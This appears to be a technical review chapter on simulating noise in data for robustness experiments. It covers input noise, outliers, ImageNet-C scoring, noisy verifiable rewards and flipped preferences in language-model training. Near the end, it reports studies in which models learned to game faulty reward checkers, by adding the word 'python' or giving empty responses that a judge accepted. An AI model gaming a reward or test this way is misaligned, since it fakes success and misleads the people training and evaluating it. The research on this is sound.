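The experimenter first chooses which columns to corrupt. Adding noise to the income column alone simulates one badly designed field on the loan form, while adding it to every column simulates careless entry throughout. Quinlan's experiments with chess positions showed how quickly such errors add up. The experimenter can't add numerical noise to a column of categories, such as the purpose of the loan, and instead replaces some of its values with values from other rows. In images, independent errors in each pixel mostly cancel when a network averages over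 a patch, since the mean of 100 pixels has a tenth of the noise of a single pixel. A change in brightness doesn't cancel, because it shifts all the pixels together.

The share of rows to corrupt depends on the fault being simulated. An imprecise instrument puts a small error in every row, while typing mistakes put large errors in a few.

The noise distribution determines how often large errors occur. Gaussian noise follows the bell curve. Laplacian noise with the same standard deviation has more values close to zero and more values far from it. About 1.4% of its errors are larger than three standard deviations, against 0.3% for Gaussian noise. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Learning under Hybrid Noise*, tried both on four small tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of data sets. One of the tables, CNAE-9, counts words in short descriptions of companies, and nearly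 all its entries are zero. Either kind of noise turns those zeros into fractions, half of them negative. Real counting errors would produce neither fractions nor negative counts. Setting the negative values to zero avoids negative counts, but the errors then no longer average zero.

Wei and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.5. Whether that is large depends on the column's scale. In the Wine table, another of the four, the standard deviation is about 315 for proline (an amino acid) and about 0.23 for hue. Without rescaling, noise of 0.5 would be negligible for proline and more than twice the natural variation for hue. Stating the noise as a multiple of each column's standard deviation is clearer.

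That standard deviation should be computed from the training rows alone, before any damage. Including the test rows would leak information about them into the training data, and computing it after the damage would make the unit grow with the noise. If income has a standard deviation of $20,000 among the 600 training loans, noise of half a standard deviation means $10,000, and any noise added to the test rows should use the same figure. If the noise imitates the error of a known instrument, the instrument's accuracy can set the size. Ginodi (2010), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, built a classifier whose main setting is the variance of the expected noise, partly because that number can come from physical knowledge.

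### How noise in an input flattens a slope

Suppose the amount a bank recovers from a borrower, *y*, depends on income, *x*, in a straight line:

*y* = *a* + β*x* + *e*,

where *e* is unrelated to *x*. The experimenter replaces *x* with *x* + *u*, where the noise *u* averages zero and is independent of everything else. Least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, estimates the slope as the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. Call the standard deviation of income σ and that of the noise τ. The noise has no relation to *y*, so the covariance stays at βσ². The variance of the input rises from σ² to σ² + τ². With plenty of data, the estimated slope is therefore

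βσ² / (σ² + τ²) = β / (1 + *k*²), with *k* = τ/σ.

Noise of half a standard deviation multiplies the slope by 1/1.25 = 0.8.

| Noise, in standard deviations of the input | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated slope, as a share of the true one | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If each extra $1,000 of income really adds $100 to the amount recovered, a model trained with *k* = 0.5 estimates the increase as $80. More data won't correct this, because the estimate converges to $80. The same kind of noise in *y* doesn't change the covariance between input and output or the variance of the input, so the estimated slope is less certain but still correct on average.

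When only a share *p* of the rows gets the noise, *pk*² replaces *k*². Errors of five standard deviations in 10% of rows shrink the slope to 1/(1 + 0.1 × 25) = 0.29 of its true value, a much larger reduction than errors of half a standard deviation in every row cause.

With several inputs, noise in one column shifts part of its estimated effect to columns correlated with it. Suppose income and a second column each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and that income has a true coefficient of 1 while the second column has no effect. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is then added to income, least squares estimates coefficients of 0.72 for income and 0.17 for the second column. An experiment that also reports which inputs matter will therefore include some that have no effect.

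Bertsimas and Ma (2024), in *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty*, proved that minimising the squared error averaged over many symmetric kinds of input noise is the same as ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients by penalising large ones. For independent noise of variance τ² in *n* rows, the penalty is *n*τ² times the sum of the squared coefficients. Such penalties often help a model that would otherwise overfit, so light input noise can raise a test score even when the experiment is run correctly.

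The formula is for straight lines, but input noise has a similar, if less tidy, effect on other learners. For example, if borrowers above a certain income always repay and the rest never do, noise in recorded income turns the sharp step in the repayment rate into a gradual rise.

### Noise in the training data, the test data or both

Ginodi mentions a case in which a company collects its training data with an expensive sensor and then puts cheaper ones into use. An archive full of old typing errors, feeding a model that will work on carefully checked forms, is the reverse. These situations need different experiments, and the slope example shows how far apart the answers can be. Take *e* = 0, so that income determines *y* exactly, and add noise of half a standard deviation. The root-mean-square errors (the square root of the average squared error), in standard deviations of *y*, are:

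| | Clean test inputs | Noisy test inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean training inputs | 0 | 0.50 |
| Noisy training inputs | 0.20 | 0.45 |

A model trained on clean data learns the right slope, so on noisy inputs it passes the full input error of 0.5 on to its prediction. A model trained on noisy data learns a slope of 0.8, so even on clean inputs its predictions miss a fifth of every deviation from the average. On noisy inputs it still makes that error, but it passes on only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the noise, so its combined error is √(0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.45, lower than the clean-data model's 0.5.

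Training on noisy inputs hurts if the inputs will be clean in use and helps if they will be equally noisy, much as Quinlan found for decision trees. Without further detail, "the error at a noise level of 0.5" in a paper could refer to 0.20, 0.45 or 0.50.

### Benchmarks that damage only the test images

The best-known test that trains networks on ordinary photographs and tests them on corrupted ones is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions include sensor noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of each image.

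The benchmark combines the 75 error rates by comparing each network with AlexNet, a deep network from 2012. For each type of corruption, it adds up the network's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet. The average of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

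A network can have a good mCE simply because it is more accurate on everything. A second measure, the relative mCE, therefore subtracts each network's error on clean images before taking the ratio. Here are some illustrative error rates for fog:

| Error rate (%) | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 44 | 60 | 66 | 72 | 78 | 84 |
| Newer network | 24 | 40 | 48 | 56 | 64 | 72 |

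The newer network's errors under fog add up to 280 and AlexNet's to 360, a ratio of 78%. After subtracting the clean error five times from each sum, the ratio is 160/140 = 114%. The newer network makes fewer mistakes in fog, but fog raises its error by more than it raises AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich found something similar in real networks, where relative robustness hardly changed between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNets.

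Both measures depend on choices made by hand. Severity 3 of fog isn't necessarily equivalent to severity 3 of blur, and the equal weights for the 15 types don't reflect how often each one occurs in camera images. When testing for a particular use, it is better to look at the separate curves for the corruptions that occur there.

Experimenters in 2026 still use grids of corruption types and strengths, though often for other purposes. CILN uses one to produce wrong labels, and *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* puts degraded images into the training set as well as the test set. The ImageNet-C score has become harder to interpret. Its rules prohibit training on the 15 corruptions, but a network trained on a vast number of web images has probably seen plenty of blur, snow and compression. Its low mCE may come from familiarity with these corruptions,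 which is useful in practice but is weak evidence of how the network would handle new kinds.

### A little noise everywhere or a few gross errors

For outputs, the standard description of gross errors is Huber's contamination model. Observations come from the distribution

(1 − ε)*G* + ε*H*,

where *G* is the distribution of good data, *H* is any other distribution and ε is the share of contamination. Alquier and Gerber (2020), in *Universal Robust Regression via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, state it row by row: each row independently keeps its values with probability 1 − ε and otherwise gets a draw from *H*. They distinguish this from adversarial contamination, in which somebody may look at all the data, pick up to a share ε of the rows and change them at will. An experiment that picks rows at random and follows a fixed recipe tests only the milder kind.

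Mild noise on every row can have the same mean squared size as gross errors on a few. Raising 5% of responses by two standard deviations adds a mean squared error of 0.05 × 2² = 0.2, and so does noise of about 0.45 standard deviations on every response. Averaging over many rows is the best remedy for the mild noise, which makes every row slightly wrong. With the gross errors, 95% of the rows are exact, so a learner that can identify the other 5% does better by ignoring them. These errors are also all positive, so they raise the average response by 0.1 standard deviations.

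The simulations of Ju and Salibián-Barrera (2020), in *Robust Boosting for Regression Problems*, show how much depends on the pattern of errors. Boosting builds a prediction from many small decision trees, each fitted to what the earlier ones got wrong. Ju and Salibián-Barrera compared several versions on artificial data with ordinary Gaussian noise, after replacing the noise in some rows with errors about 20 times as large. The table gives root-mean-square errors on clean test sets, averaged over 100 runs with 300 training rows and ten inputs:

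| Version of boosting | No outliers | 20%, up or down | 10%, all up | 20%, all up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared loss | 1.00 | 2.23 | 2.46 | 3.53 |
| Huber loss | 1.01 | 2.14 | 1.86 | 3.49 |
| Absolute loss | 1.08 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| RRBoost (their method) | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.09 |

Errors in one direction harm a squared-loss fit more than errors in both directions, because squared loss fits the average. If 20% of the outputs have errors of +20, the average rises by four times the normal noise. Errors in both directions cancel on average and mainly add scatter.

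The row for the Huber loss shows why the choice of contamination rate matters. This loss is quadratic for small errors and linear above a threshold, so large errors affect the fit less than they would under the squared loss. Here the threshold is the 90th percentile of the current errors. The loss helps quite a bit with 10% outliers, but with 20% the threshold falls among the outliers' errors, and the loss protects hardly better than the squared loss. Many robust methods have a setting that limits how much contamination they can handle, and a fair test includes at least one rate above that limit.

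Statisticians call the limit of such protection the *breakdown point*. *Outlier-robust neural network training* (Okuno and Yagishita, 2023) defines it as the smallest share of rows that can push an estimate to infinity when their values are replaced arbitrarily. For least squares, a single row is enough. A *trimmed loss*, which counts only the *h* smallest of *n* squared errors, raises the breakdown point to (*n* − *h* + 1)/*n*. If the learner discards a tenth of 600 rows, that is 61 rows.

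A high breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays finite. This guarantee is weak for a neural network, whose predictions can shift towards each outlier even when its weights stay moderate. On an artificial wavy surface with 3% outliers, Okuno and Yagishita's network had a mean squared error of 0.187 with the trimmed loss alone, 0.356 with only a penalty on rough functions, and 0.064 with both. The trimmed loss alone left sharp peaks around the outliers.

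### Outliers in the inputs

Alquier and Gerber also compared outliers in the response with outliers in an input. Their artificial data had eight independent inputs with a standard deviation of 1 and true coefficients from 4 down to 1. In 3% of the rows, they replaced either the response with a value near 10 or the first input with a value near 5. These are the errors in the estimated coefficients with 5,000 rows, over 25 repetitions:

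| Method | Clean | Response outliers | Input outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares | 0.053 | 0.250 | 1.771 |
| Least absolute deviations | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.183 |
| Established robust estimator | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Alquier and Gerber's main estimator | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.054 |

The drop in the first input's coefficient explains nearly all of the 1.771. Replacing 3% of that input with values near 5 raises its mean square from 1 to about 0.97 + 0.03 × 26 = 1.75, and the input is still related to the response in only 97% of the rows. Its coefficient therefore falls from 4 to 4 × 0.97/1.75 = 2.22, an error of 1.78.

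The input outliers are more extreme than the response outliers. The responses have a standard deviation of about 8, so a value of 10 is unremarkable, while an input value of 5 is five standard deviations out. But this difference explains little of the gap in error. By similar arithmetic, replacement responses near 40, also about five standard deviations out, would give least squares an error of only about 0.4.

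Outliers in the response barely affect least absolute deviations, which minimises the sum of absolute errors, but outliers in the inputs raise its error to more than four times its level on clean data. A method that passes a test with damaged responses may therefore fail with damaged inputs, and a claim such as "robust to 3% outliers" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the outliers were in the inputs or the responses.

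### What a contaminated test set rewards

If an experimenter raises 5% of the responses in both the training set and the test set by two standard deviations, a predictor that always gives the true value will match the recorded response on 95% of the test rows and fall two standard deviations below it on the rest. Its root-mean-square error will be √(0.05 × 2²) ≈ 0.45 standard deviations, compared with zero on a clean test set.

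This penalty differs between learners, so it can change their ranking and put a learner whose predictions were distorted by outliers ahead of a more accurate one. Suppose a second predictor is 0.1 standard deviations too high everywhere because it has absorbed the average effect of the outliers. Its error on the contaminated test set is √(0.95 × 0.1² + 0.05 × 1.9²) = 0.44, slightly better than the perfect predictor's. On the clean set its error is 0.1, while the perfect predictor's is 0.

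Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance*, studied this conflict for linear regression with many inputs. They measure the error on new data with the same kind of outliers separately from the error on clean data. In their main case, a share ε of the responses is unrelated to the inputs. The average response for given inputs is then only 1 − ε times the true value, so the best predictor for contaminated data shrinks every coefficient by that factor. With 10% outliers, it underestimates every deviation from the average by a tenth. They show that, as the sample grows, tuning on contaminated data can lead to the best possible error on such data while the error on clean data never goes to zero. Correcting this requires a clean validation set or outside knowledge of how large the coefficients should be.

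The score on contaminated data is the right one for predicting records as clerks will enter them, errors included, but a bank that wants to know how much money it will actually get back needs the score on clean data.

A contaminated test set also makes the scores less stable. If each of 200 test rows has a 5% chance of being an outlier, the test set will usually contain 4 to 16 outliers, and the perfect predictor's error will usually be between 0.28 and 0.57.

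### Trimmed error

Real regression data may contain outliers that nobody injected, so even an untouched test set may not be clean. Ju and Salibián-Barrera chose five data sets in which earlier analyses had found possible outliers, and scored the learners with a *trimmed* root-mean-square error. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the learner's error on every test row, and the median of those errors.
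2. Measure the typical distance of the errors from that median with the median absolute deviation (MAD), rescaled to be comparable to a standard deviation.
3. Drop every row whose error lies more than three MADs from the median, and compute the root-mean-square error of the rest.

Trimming removes the rows whose errors are far from the median error, so a few absurd test values can't dominate the score. The score counts the full error on each remaining row, not its distance from the median, so a learner that predicts too high on every row still scores badly.

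Trimming hides a model's failure on a minority of cases. If a model has typical errors of 1 on 90% of the loans and 10 on the remaining 10%, all late payers, its root-mean-square error is √(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100) = 3.3, but its trimmed error is about 1. Trimming excludes the late payers as bad data, although their records are correct and the errors come from the model.

The dropped rows also differ between learners, because the limit depends on each learner's own errors. A learner with large errors everywhere has a large MAD and keeps most of its rows, while one with small errors on most rows may drop the rows on which it did worst. A comparison is safer if the same rule, fixed before any training, determines which rows to leave out for every learner. Otherwise, a paper should report the ordinary error and the share of rows dropped alongside the trimmed error.

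Trimming is easier to defend when the experimenter has injected the contamination and can check whether trimming works. On artificial data, Okuno and Yagishita dropped the largest tenth of the errors on a contaminated validation set and compared the resulting scores with the errors on clean test data. The trimmed scores and the clean test errors had a correlation of 0.86 across the settings they tried.

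### How published experiments set the noise

The following experiments all used public tables of modest size, but they tested rather different things:

| | Data | Damage | Test rows | Repetitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ju and Salibián-Barrera | 5 tables, 103 to 4,177 rows | Noise in all training and validation responses, with 20% gross errors or heavy tails | Original, trimmed error | 50 random 60/20/20 splits |
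| Okuno and Yagishita | 3 tables, 345 to 414 rows | 5% of training responses raised by two standard deviations | Original | 5 random 70/30 splits |
| Bertsimas and Ma | 10 tables, 193 to 4,898 rows | Noise in the inputs at six strengths | As noisy as the training rows | 10 noise seeds per setting, 80/20 splits |
| Wei and colleagues | 4 tables, 178 to 5,000 rows | Noise in the training inputs plus 30% or 60% symmetric label noise | Original | 5 random 80/20 splits |

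The size of an "outlier" varies greatly between experiments. The gross errors are about eight standard deviations of the original response in the boosting experiment and two in the network experiment. After a shift of two standard deviations, about half of the damaged values still lie within the normal range of the response (if it follows a bell curve), and a learner can detect them only by comparing them with the inputs. The network experiment is arguably the more realistic test, but it is lenient on a method that discards 10% of the rows when only 5% are wrong.

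The boosting experiment combines both kinds of damage, with gross errors in 20% of responses and Gaussian noise of about 0.4 standard deviations in the other 80%. On a table of aerofoil noise measurements, RRBoost's trimmed error rose from 1.58 on the original data to 2.56, whether the gross errors went both ways or only upwards. On three of the other four tables, its error was also the same for both patterns. This suggests that the mild noise caused most of RRBoost's loss, but only a run with the mild noise alone could confirm it. The effect of the gross errors is clearer for boosting with squared loss, whose error on the aerofoil data rose from 1.72 to 6.49 when they went both ways and to 12.7 when they all went upwards.

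The network experiment lacks a baseline, such as always predicting the average response. On a dataset of car fuel consumption, Okuno and Yagishita's best setting had a mean squared error of 0.211, which is plausible only if they had rescaled the response to a variance of about 1. On that scale, the baseline's error would be about 1. On the Liver Disorders dataset, their method's error was between 1.5 and 1.7 and the best competitor's was 1.146, so apparently no network did better than predicting the average.

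In Bertsimas and Ma's experiment, the noise strength ρ runs from 0.001 to 0.3 on columns rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They added the noise before splitting the data, so the test rows are noisy too. Four shapes of noise, ten tables, six strengths and ten seeds made 2,400 runs. But ρ means something different for each shape. In the "box" shape it limits the error in each entry, so at ρ = 0.3 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.17. In the "ellipsoidal" shape, as the paper defines it, ρ limits the square root of the sum of squared errors across the whole table. For the abalone data, with 4,177 rows and nine columns, that leaves an average error of at most 0.0015 per entry, about a hundredth of the box noise. The "diamond" and "budget" shapes allow even less.

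This probably explains why cross-validation (choosing a setting by its score on held-out rows) picked the same penalty for all ten noise seeds in every case under those last two shapes, but in only 23% of cases under the box shape. The averaged method's reported advantage, 0.4 to 0.9% on average, is therefore little evidence of how the methods compare under strong noise, except for the box shape, where the advantage shrank as the noise grew.

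Wei and colleagues corrupted inputs and labels together, which is closer to most real data than corrupting either alone. Their results for tabular data cover three combinations: input noise of 0.2 with 30% label noise, 0.2 with 60%, and 0.5 with 60%. On Waveform, a tabular dataset with three classes, Co-Teaching's accuracy under Gaussian noise was 81.6%, 71.6% and 70.3%, respectively. Increasing the label noise lowered accuracy by ten points, and increasing the input noise lowered it by about one more. This difference reflects the chosen rates more than the two kinds of noise, because 60% symmetric label noise is close to 67%, the rate at which labels in a three-class problem carry no information.

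On Glass, the second-smallest dataset, Co-Teaching fell from 57.7% to 38.5% and then rose to 48.2% as the input noise increased. The added noise is unlikely to have caused a ten-point improvement. The test set has only 43 rows, so each row accounts for 2.3 points, and five repetitions are too few to average out that much random variation.

An experiment with only three combinations also can't show whether the two kinds of noise make each other worse. It needs all four: clean data, noisy inputs only, noisy labels only, and both. If accuracy is 90% on clean data, 85% with noisy inputs and 80% with noisy labels, it would be 75% with both if the effects simply added up. A result of 65% would mean that the two kinds of noise together lower accuracy by ten points more than the sum of their separate effects.

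## Checking that the injected errors are errors: preferences and rewards in language-model training

Reversing a loan's label makes it wrong, provided the original was right. It is harder to be sure that a change to a language model's training data introduces an error. If the experimenter replaces the recorded answer to a maths problem, the replacement may be another correct answer, or the same answer in a different notation. If the experimenter reverses someone's judgement that one text is better than another, nearly as many people may agree with the reversed judgement as with the original.

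### Preferences, rewards and what a flip does to them

*Preference training* uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person or another model preferred. The usual statistical description, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

If answer A's score is 2.2 higher than answer B's, A wins 90% of the time. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of answers with a recorded winner and loser. It treats an answer's score as proportional to how much training has raised the logarithm of the answer's probability, and trains the model to score winners above losers. To flip a preference, the experimenter swaps the winner and the loser.

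*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses questions with recorded answers. The model writes a group of responses to each question, often 16. A checking program compares each final answer with the recorded one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the question has no effect.

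An experimenter can inject errors in two ways. Flipping the rewards gives every right response a reward of 0 and every wrong response a reward of 1. Replacing the recorded answer with a wrong one also gives right responses 0, but only responses with that wrong answer get 1. All other wrong responses still correctly get 0.

### Wrong answers that were right

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that, on the 500 maths problems in MATH-500, a model trained entirely on wrong answers scored within 5 points of the same model trained on correct ones. The result suggested that accurate answer keys were hardly worth paying for.

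Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, went back to the data. The "wrong" answers were ones that the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced and a checker had rejected. Zhu and Kang read 20 of them at random and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, of which the key listed only one. In other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form, such as a decimal in place of a root. They then checked the whole set:

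1. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro listed all the correct answers to each question.
2. A program compared the supposedly wrong answer with that list.
3. If the program found no match, GPT-5 judged whether the answer was equivalent to anything on the list.
4. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 random cases by hand, added any errors by the judge to its instructions, ran it again and inspected a new sample.

This removed 16.4% of the data, or about 2,500 questions, and left 12,769. The nominal noise rate of 100% had therefore actually been about 84%.

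In the last sample of 100, the judge made no errors. If its true error rate were 3%, a sample of that size would contain no errors only 0.97<sup>100</sup> = 4.8% of the time, so Zhu and Kang put the upper limit on the error rate at 3% with 95% confidence. They drew a new sample after each change to the instructions, which matters because the old sample could only show that the judge had stopped making the errors they already knew about.

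The limit applies to the judge's comparisons and doesn't directly cover valid answers that GPT-5 Pro left off its list. The first sample gives some reason to suspect that a few such answers remain. If the true share of correct answers were 16.4%, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time.

After the removal, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct ones. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME competition problems and 8.5 on AMC problems. The average gap across the tests grew from 1.5 points at 10% noise to 9.8 at 100%. Five algorithms that might have reduced the damage still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training at 50% noise, including one that had been given the true noise rate.

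The MATH-500 result is the most reliable, because nine points there equal 45 questions. The 2024 and 2025 AIME papers have 60 questions in total, so ten points equal about six questions. An appendix gives slightly different losses at 100% noise (8.6, 11.4 and 8.9 points), and Zhu and Kang don't state how many training runs each figure is based on. The gap also depends on when training stops. The model trained on wrong answers did best around step 200 and then declined, while the one trained on correct answers was still improving near step 600.

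Shao and colleagues' 5 points and the new 9 come from different studies, although Zhu and Kang copied most of the earlier settings. Training on the data before and after the removal, with the same code and seeds, would directly test how much the 16.4% contributed.

### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang also tested errors that were already in the data. The BIRD data set pairs questions in English with database queries that should answer them, and earlier audits had found many of the queries to be wrong. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples at random. One author proposed a correction and another verified it, and they repeated this until the correction passed. They changed 372 of the 600 examples (62%).

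Zhu and Kang then trained five language models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected examples. Training on the originals gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. The test set also contained errors, so they used a version in which others had corrected 161 of the 498 examples.

This design removes natural errors, whereas the usual experiment adds artificial ones. It compares only two noise rates, 62% and roughly zero, but the errors are ones that annotators actually make. It takes modest effort when a few hundred examples are enough for training.

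### Rewards with no information in them

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, against 29.1 with correct rewards. Mislabelled answers can't explain this surprising gain. Random rewards don't depend on an answer key, so there were no hidden correct answers to learn from.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, set out three competing explanations for why random rewards can improve a model. The first is that the algorithm's limit on how far each update can go amplifies habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. The second is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The third is that random rewards help strong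 models more generally, since some models outside the Qwen family also improve. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the Qwen model, and Llama models improved little or got worse.

A rise in score after training on bad rewards doesn't show that the model learned from them. Zhu and Kang therefore added a control that rewarded any response with its final answer in the required box, right or wrong. Training on wrong answers did no better than this control, and on some tests it did up to 5.6 points worse. The apparent gains from wrong answers could therefore have come from learning to use the box.

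Another control replaced each recorded answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. The trained model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained one, so "random answers" and "random rewards" are very different treatments. A likely reason is that almost no response matches a random number, so most groups get only zeros and have no effect. When one response in 16 does match by luck, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns its reward into +3.9, which pushes the model very strongly towards a wrong answer.

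### The signal factor

Two error rates describe a faulty checker: the share *a* of wrong responses that it accepts and the share *b* of right responses that it rejects. A right response has an average reward of 1 − *b* and a wrong one has an average reward of *a*. The difference is

*J* = (1 − *b*) − *a* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

GRPO subtracts the group average, so only this difference can determine the direction of training. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed that after division by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, the average advantage of right responses over wrong ones is *J*/σ. In their simplified model, the share *p* of wrong responses falls at a speed proportional to (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)². The model improves if *J* is positive, drifts if *J* is zero, and is taken over by wrong responses if *J* is negative.

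When the experimenter flips rewards at random with probability ε, both error rates are ε and *J* = 1 − 2ε. The same factor shrinks the lead of the best rule in Angluin and Laird's coin-toss model. If the checker already makes errors, the flips multiply its *J* by this factor. In figures Gupta and Joshi collected for MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right responses and accepted no wrong ones, so its *J* was 0.90. A language-model checker rejected 16.2% of right responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its *J* was 0.50. Flipping 20% of the rewards multiplies these values by 0.6, to 0.54 and 0.30. The results in the "0% noise" column of a reward experiment therefore depend on the checker's own errors.

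The two error rates do unequal damage at the same *J* because they change σ differently. For a question that the model gets right 10% of the time, *J*/σ is 3.3 with a perfect checker, 2.7 with one that rejects 30% of right responses, and only 1.5 with one that accepts 30% of wrong responses. This fits a result from Rad and colleagues' programming tasks, which were hard for the model. At *J* = 0.3, its final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. On easy questions, false rejections do more damage.

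With correct rewards, the score was 20.8. In theory, noise with a positive *J* only slows training, and the model eventually becomes as accurate as it would with clean rewards. But most experiments stop after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning results in a lower score.

The factor *J* also explains why "50% noise" can mean different things. Flipping half of all rewards at random gives *J* = 0. Replacing half of the recorded answers with wrong ones makes the checker reject all right responses to those questions (*b* = 1) and accept the share *m* of wrong responses that match the recorded answer, so *J* = −*m* on those questions. Averaged over all questions, *J* is (1 − *m*)/2, which is above zero unless every wrong response matches. This is probably why Zhu and Kang's models still learned a good deal at 50% noise. Their noise was relatively harmful because the wrong answers came from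 the model itself, which makes *m* large. During training, the model earned an average reward 149% higher on the wrong answers than on the correct ones.

### Flipping questions, flipping responses and errors a model can exploit

A flip can apply to all 16 responses to a question or to each response separately. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues compared the two directly on programming tasks. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups left the best validation score within 2 points of the clean run's. Flipping 10% of responses individually lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

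*J* is the same for both at equal flip rates, so the difference must have another cause, and groups in which all the responses are right probably explain much of it. If the experimenter flips the whole group, all the rewards are still equal and the question still has no effect on training. If each of 16 responses has a 10% chance of a flip, at least one reward changes in 81% of such groups. One false zero among 15 ones becomes −3.9 after GRPO's scaling, so the algorithm strongly discourages a correct response. These errors cancel on average, but they add a lot of noise to the updates.

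Lv and colleagues flipped rewards by question at much higher rates. Gupta and Joshi give a MATH-500 score of 72.0% for Qwen2.5-7B with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips and 4.8% before training. At 50% the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts when *J* = 0. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where *J* is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The tolerance to flipped rewards measured on one family of models may not hold for another.

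Errors that depend on what the model writes can do far more harm than random ones. In arithmetic tasks by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted any response that contained the word "python". After training, only 0.6% of answers were correct, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. The initial error rate doesn't predict this. If 1% of wrong responses contain the word at the start of training, *a* is 0.01 and *J* is 0.99. But those responses always get the reward, so training makes the word more common until it appears in every response and *a* approaches 1. When the word triggered the reward only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it, because trying to solve the problem earned more reward.

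Whether a model finds such a trigger can depend on the random seed. Li, Wu and Liu trained a model against another language model that judged its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that five of the experiment's ten seeds collapsed on maths problems, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. An average over all ten seeds would not represent either group.

Gupta and Joshi use these differences to reconcile claims that training tolerates faulty rewards with Zhu and Kang's finding that noise is destructive. In their explanation, the results showing tolerance come mainly from random flips, and those showing damage come mainly from wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes. This seems right for the flip experiments, but it doesn't support the claim about training on 100% wrong answers, because about one-sixth of the answers in that data set were correct.

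### Flipped preferences

Random flips weaken preferences by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, as rewards. If the true probability that A beats B is *p*, the recorded probability is

½ + (1 − 2ε)(*p* − ½).

For a pair that A should win 90% of the time, the records and the score difference that fits them are:

| Share flipped | 0% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A recorded as the winner | 90% | 74% | 58% | 50% | 42% |
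| Score difference, A minus B | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0 | −0.32 |

When 50% of the preference labels are flipped at random, they give no information about which answer is better, so no method can learn this from them. Above 50%, a method that treats the labels as correct learns to prefer the worse answer.

Flipping a record that was already wrong makes it right. If a share *e* of the records is wrong at the start, flipping a random share ε brings the actual error rate to *e* + ε(1 − 2*e*). For example, if 25% are wrong at the start, flipping 20% raises the error rate by only ten points, to 35%.

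A single record isn't enough to tell whether a preference is wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculated in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that if flipped and unflipped records are equally likely, even someone who knows the true scores will misjudge whether a record was flipped in a share 1/(1 + e<sup>|*d*|</sup>) of cases, where *d* is the score difference. That share is 10% when the scores imply a 90:10 preference between the two responses. An audit of preference data therefore needs several judgements per pair.

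Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, flipped up to 40% of the pairs in two data sets and trained Pythia-1B, a small language model. The table shows the results for plain DPO. Accuracy is the share of unflipped test pairs in which the model scores the recorded winner higher. The win rate is how often another language model rates the trained model's answers above those it gave before preference training, with ties counting half.

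| Share flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback, accuracy | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| UltraFeedback, win rate | 67.0 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| HH_Golden, accuracy | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| HH_Golden, win rate | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |

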